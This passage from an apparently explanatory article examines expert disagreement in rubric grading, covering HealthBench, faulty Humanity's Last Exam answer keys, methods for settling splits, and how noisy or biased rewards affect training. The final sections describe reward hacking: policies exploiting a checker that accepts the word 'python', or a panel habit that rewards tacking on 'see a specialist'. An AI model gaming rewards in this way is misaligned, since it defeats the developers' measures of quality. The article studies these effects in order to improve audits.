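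The result for good answers is almost automatic, because the quality measure and the disagreement rate come from the same verdicts. If 94% of the verdicts in a group are "met", at most 12% of its two-physician cases can be split. The result for bad answers contradicts the conclusion, since their 38.5% disagreement rate is far above the average. But the lowest-quality group is broad and may mix hopeless answers with mediocre ones, so physicians might still agree on the hopeless ones. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that they measured quality and disagreement from the same verdicts. When they left each case's own verdicts out of its quality score, quality explained only 3.0% of the variation in disagreement.

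No physician graded the same case twice, so it is also unknown how often they would disagree with their own earlier verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined borderline samples repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. An auditor can measure this by adding ten repeated answers to each expert's reading without saying so. If an expert reverses half of those verdicts, the panel may need to settle its disagreements by reading more carefully rather than by debating medicine.

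### Wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam

Experts also disagree about answers that are supposed to be either right or wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in many fields, each with a fixed answer. Reviewers did not have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than about five minutes.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam with human reviewers and AI tools. About 29% had answers that were incorrect or misleading by the standard of published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues give lower estimates of how often experts dispute an answer: 15.4% across the whole benchmark and about 18% in biology,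 chemistry and health. Their estimate rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count. These estimates therefore depend partly on how dissent is counted and on whether the question's author can reply.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Alibaba reviewed the whole benchmark. Outside specialists first checked each question and answer, several models attempted the question eight times, and in-house experts made the decision. If a question was faulty but repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose or combined them. Repairs could not change what the question was meant to test. The team kept 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain.

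The models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on questions whose text or answer the team had corrected, with GPT-5.2 going from 14.4% to 52.5%. Used in a training reward, the old answer keys would have penalised many of those correct answers. But some of the rise may come from how the questions were selected, because the models' own attempts helped to identify suspicious keys.

The type of fault varied by field. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, more than 92% were well posed, but 38.2% had an invalid answer. In engineering and the humanities, most of the questions that failed were uncertain, partly because the team attempted repairs only in fields where it thought experts could settle the answer.

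One corrected question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. It asked for the expected acceptance rate if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips round the two calculations slightly differently. The corrected answer is exactly 1, because the two sets of probabilities are identical in theory. An engineer who had measured the rate could defend the first answer, so adding "in theory" to the question would help as much as changing the answer key.

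### Is the dispute about fact, standards or wording?

That example looks like a dispute over fact but is at least partly one over wording. Telling these apart matters because evidence can settle a factual dispute but can't determine what a developer should value. The following invented disputes concern the metformin rubric:

| Dispute over | Example | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | One physician says the daily maximum is 2,550 milligrams, and another says 2,000 | The drug labels, which give the first figure for ordinary tablets and the second for a common extended-release version |
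| Standards | One physician wants the answer to state a starting dose, and another thinks that only the prescriber should | A decision by whoever is responsible for the product, after hearing both physicians |
| Wording | Does "see your doctor if you feel unwell" meet the criterion "advises follow-up"? | A criterion that says what kind of follow-up counts |

To find out why two experts disagree, an auditor can ask each to write down a reason before hearing the other's, then show both of them two explicit versions of the criterion, such as "asks for a repeat blood test" and "says when to see a doctor". If the experts now agree on whether the answer meets each version and on which version the rubric should use, only the original wording caused the dispute. If they prefer different versions, they disagree about standards. If they still disagree on whether the answer meets one of the versions,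 one of them has misread the answer or they disagree about a fact.

The Thai bar examiners disagreed over essays that omitted the decisive section. This was a dispute over standards, since each examiner had to decide how much the omission mattered.

When an audit leaves a dispute over standards open, the model judge may still take a side. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests judges on pairs of answers where each answer is better on some criteria and the rubric doesn't state which criteria matter more. The instructions prohibited extra weights, priorities and majority voting. In all 577 cases where a judge consistently chose a winner that the rubric didn't support, it chose the answer that was better on more criteria, as majority voting would. If physicians can't agree whether a short answer is better than a complete one, the judge may decide for them without anybody noticing.

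### Choosing a way to settle the split

| Method | Where it works best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slips by individual reviewers | The minority may be the only ones who know the relevant fact |
| Discussion until consensus | Facts and wording | The most senior or stubborn person prevails |
| Senior adjudicator | Facts within the adjudicator's specialty | One person's habits become the standard |
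| Abstention | Questions that nobody available can settle | Hard cases disappear from the data |
| Rewriting the criterion | Wording | The new text suits the judges and not the experts |
| Dropping the criterion | Minor points that nobody can judge reliably | A rubric gap |
| Rewarding either answer | Standards, when both positions are defensible | The policy learns whichever answer is easier |

A majority vote needs at least three experts, and most HealthBench cases have two. *MedDialogRubrics* describes a panel of three who vote on whether to keep each draft criterion. Two votes are enough to keep one, but the experts also write comments that inform the final wording, so a dissenter can still improve a criterion the majority kept.

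Majority votes are least reliable when judges disagree. *RubricEval* (2026) reports that when four model judges agreed on a criterion, they were right 96.6% of the time. When they disagreed, the majority was right 69.5% of the time and the best single judge 79.9%. These judges were models, and human majorities may do better. *RubricEval* sends disputed criteria back for a closer look and discards those that remain unclear.

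A senior adjudicator needs more information than the first two experts had. On HealthBench, a third physician with the same information would probably disagree with either of the first two about as often as they disagreed with each other, so the third verdict would only add another vote. Alibaba's adjudicators had two proposed corrections with notes explaining them. Discussion offers similar information, but the experts should record their own verdicts first so that the audit can measure how much they disagreed.

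Abstaining is more useful when the auditor records why nobody could decide. Zhai and colleagues labelled each of their 689 uncertain questions with why it was uncertain and what type of specialist was needed to resolve it. Mathematicians marking proofs could also decline one they couldn't judge. In training, abstaining means leaving the question out until the right specialist has looked at it.

Leaving out disputed cases can also make a grader look better than it is. Tests that compare a judge with the physicians' majority on HealthBench usually exclude ties. Nearly every case has grades from only two physicians, so excluding ties removes almost every disagreement, and the judge's agreement score is based almost entirely on cases where the physicians agreed.

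One remedy for a badly worded criterion is to have a model rewrite it. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five judges from three companies. An editing model rewrote the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most and, as a control, an equal number of other parts. It saw the judges' reasons but no human ratings.

On a set of news summaries, the judges' agreement with each other rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters, and by almost nothing in the control. Their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. On HealthBench, the rewriting improved neither kind of agreement. Agreement with physicians fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. An audit would have the experts who disagreed rewrite the criteria, which the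 experiment didn't test.

Rewarding either answer suits cases like the patient with diabetes and heart failure, for whom both metformin and empagliflozin may be reasonable, but the credit has to be equal. If two of three physicians prefer metformin and the developer divides ten points in proportion to their votes, metformin earns 6.7 points and empagliflozin 3.3. Over many steps, the policy would move towards metformin much as it would under a majority vote.

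### Random disagreement and shared bias

How much an unresolved disagreement harms training depends on whether the policy can learn to profit from it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their frequency. If errors depend only on whether an answer is right, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^{+}+(1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-})\,r^*$$

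Here $r^*$ is the correct reward, 1 or 0, and $\tilde r$ is the reward the policy receives. A wrong answer receives 1 with probability $\rho^{+}$, and a right answer receives 0 with probability $\rho^{-}$. Right answers therefore earn $J=1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$ more reward on average than wrong ones, and training depends on this gap. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses the same quantity to measure how far a checker's verdicts depart from guessing.

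Suppose that every disagreement between physicians on HealthBench came from independent errors and that each physician errs with probability $p$. Two physicians then disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which equals 0.225 when $p$ is about 0.13. A reward based on one physician's verdicts would have a $J$ of about 0.74, so right answers would still earn more reward than wrong ones on average, with about three quarters of the gap that error-free verdicts would give. Using the majority verdict of three such physicians would raise $J$ to 0.91.

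Experiments in mathematics suggest that a policy can often, though not always, tolerate a lot of random error in its rewards. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a policy's final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%. A different model collapsed with 30% flipped. In code training, flipping the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups of answers did less harm than flipping them for 10% of single answers. Nobody seems to have run the same test with physicians' disagreements.

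A bias that the experts share is more dangerous than random disagreement. Suppose all the physicians on a panel mark a safety criterion as met whenever an answer ends with "see a specialist", even if the referral is pointless. They agree perfectly, so kappa is 1, and the policy can earn the points by adding that sentence to every answer. In one experiment in the review, the experimenters altered a checker so that it wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The policy ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% when trained with the normal checker. When the loophole worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. In the equation from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, random disagreement is part of the noise, and the panel's shared habit is part of the bias.

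Settling a disagreement can therefore create a loophole. If two of three physicians accept the pointless referral, it is rewarded two thirds of the time when one randomly chosen physician decides, but every time when the majority decides. An auditor who uses a majority vote should keep the dissenting verdicts and check whether the same person or the same reason is repeatedly outvoted.

Unanimous verdicts need some checking too. A physician from another specialty or country can read ten of the answers the panel passed unanimously, and the engineer can search those answers for a sentence that most of them share.
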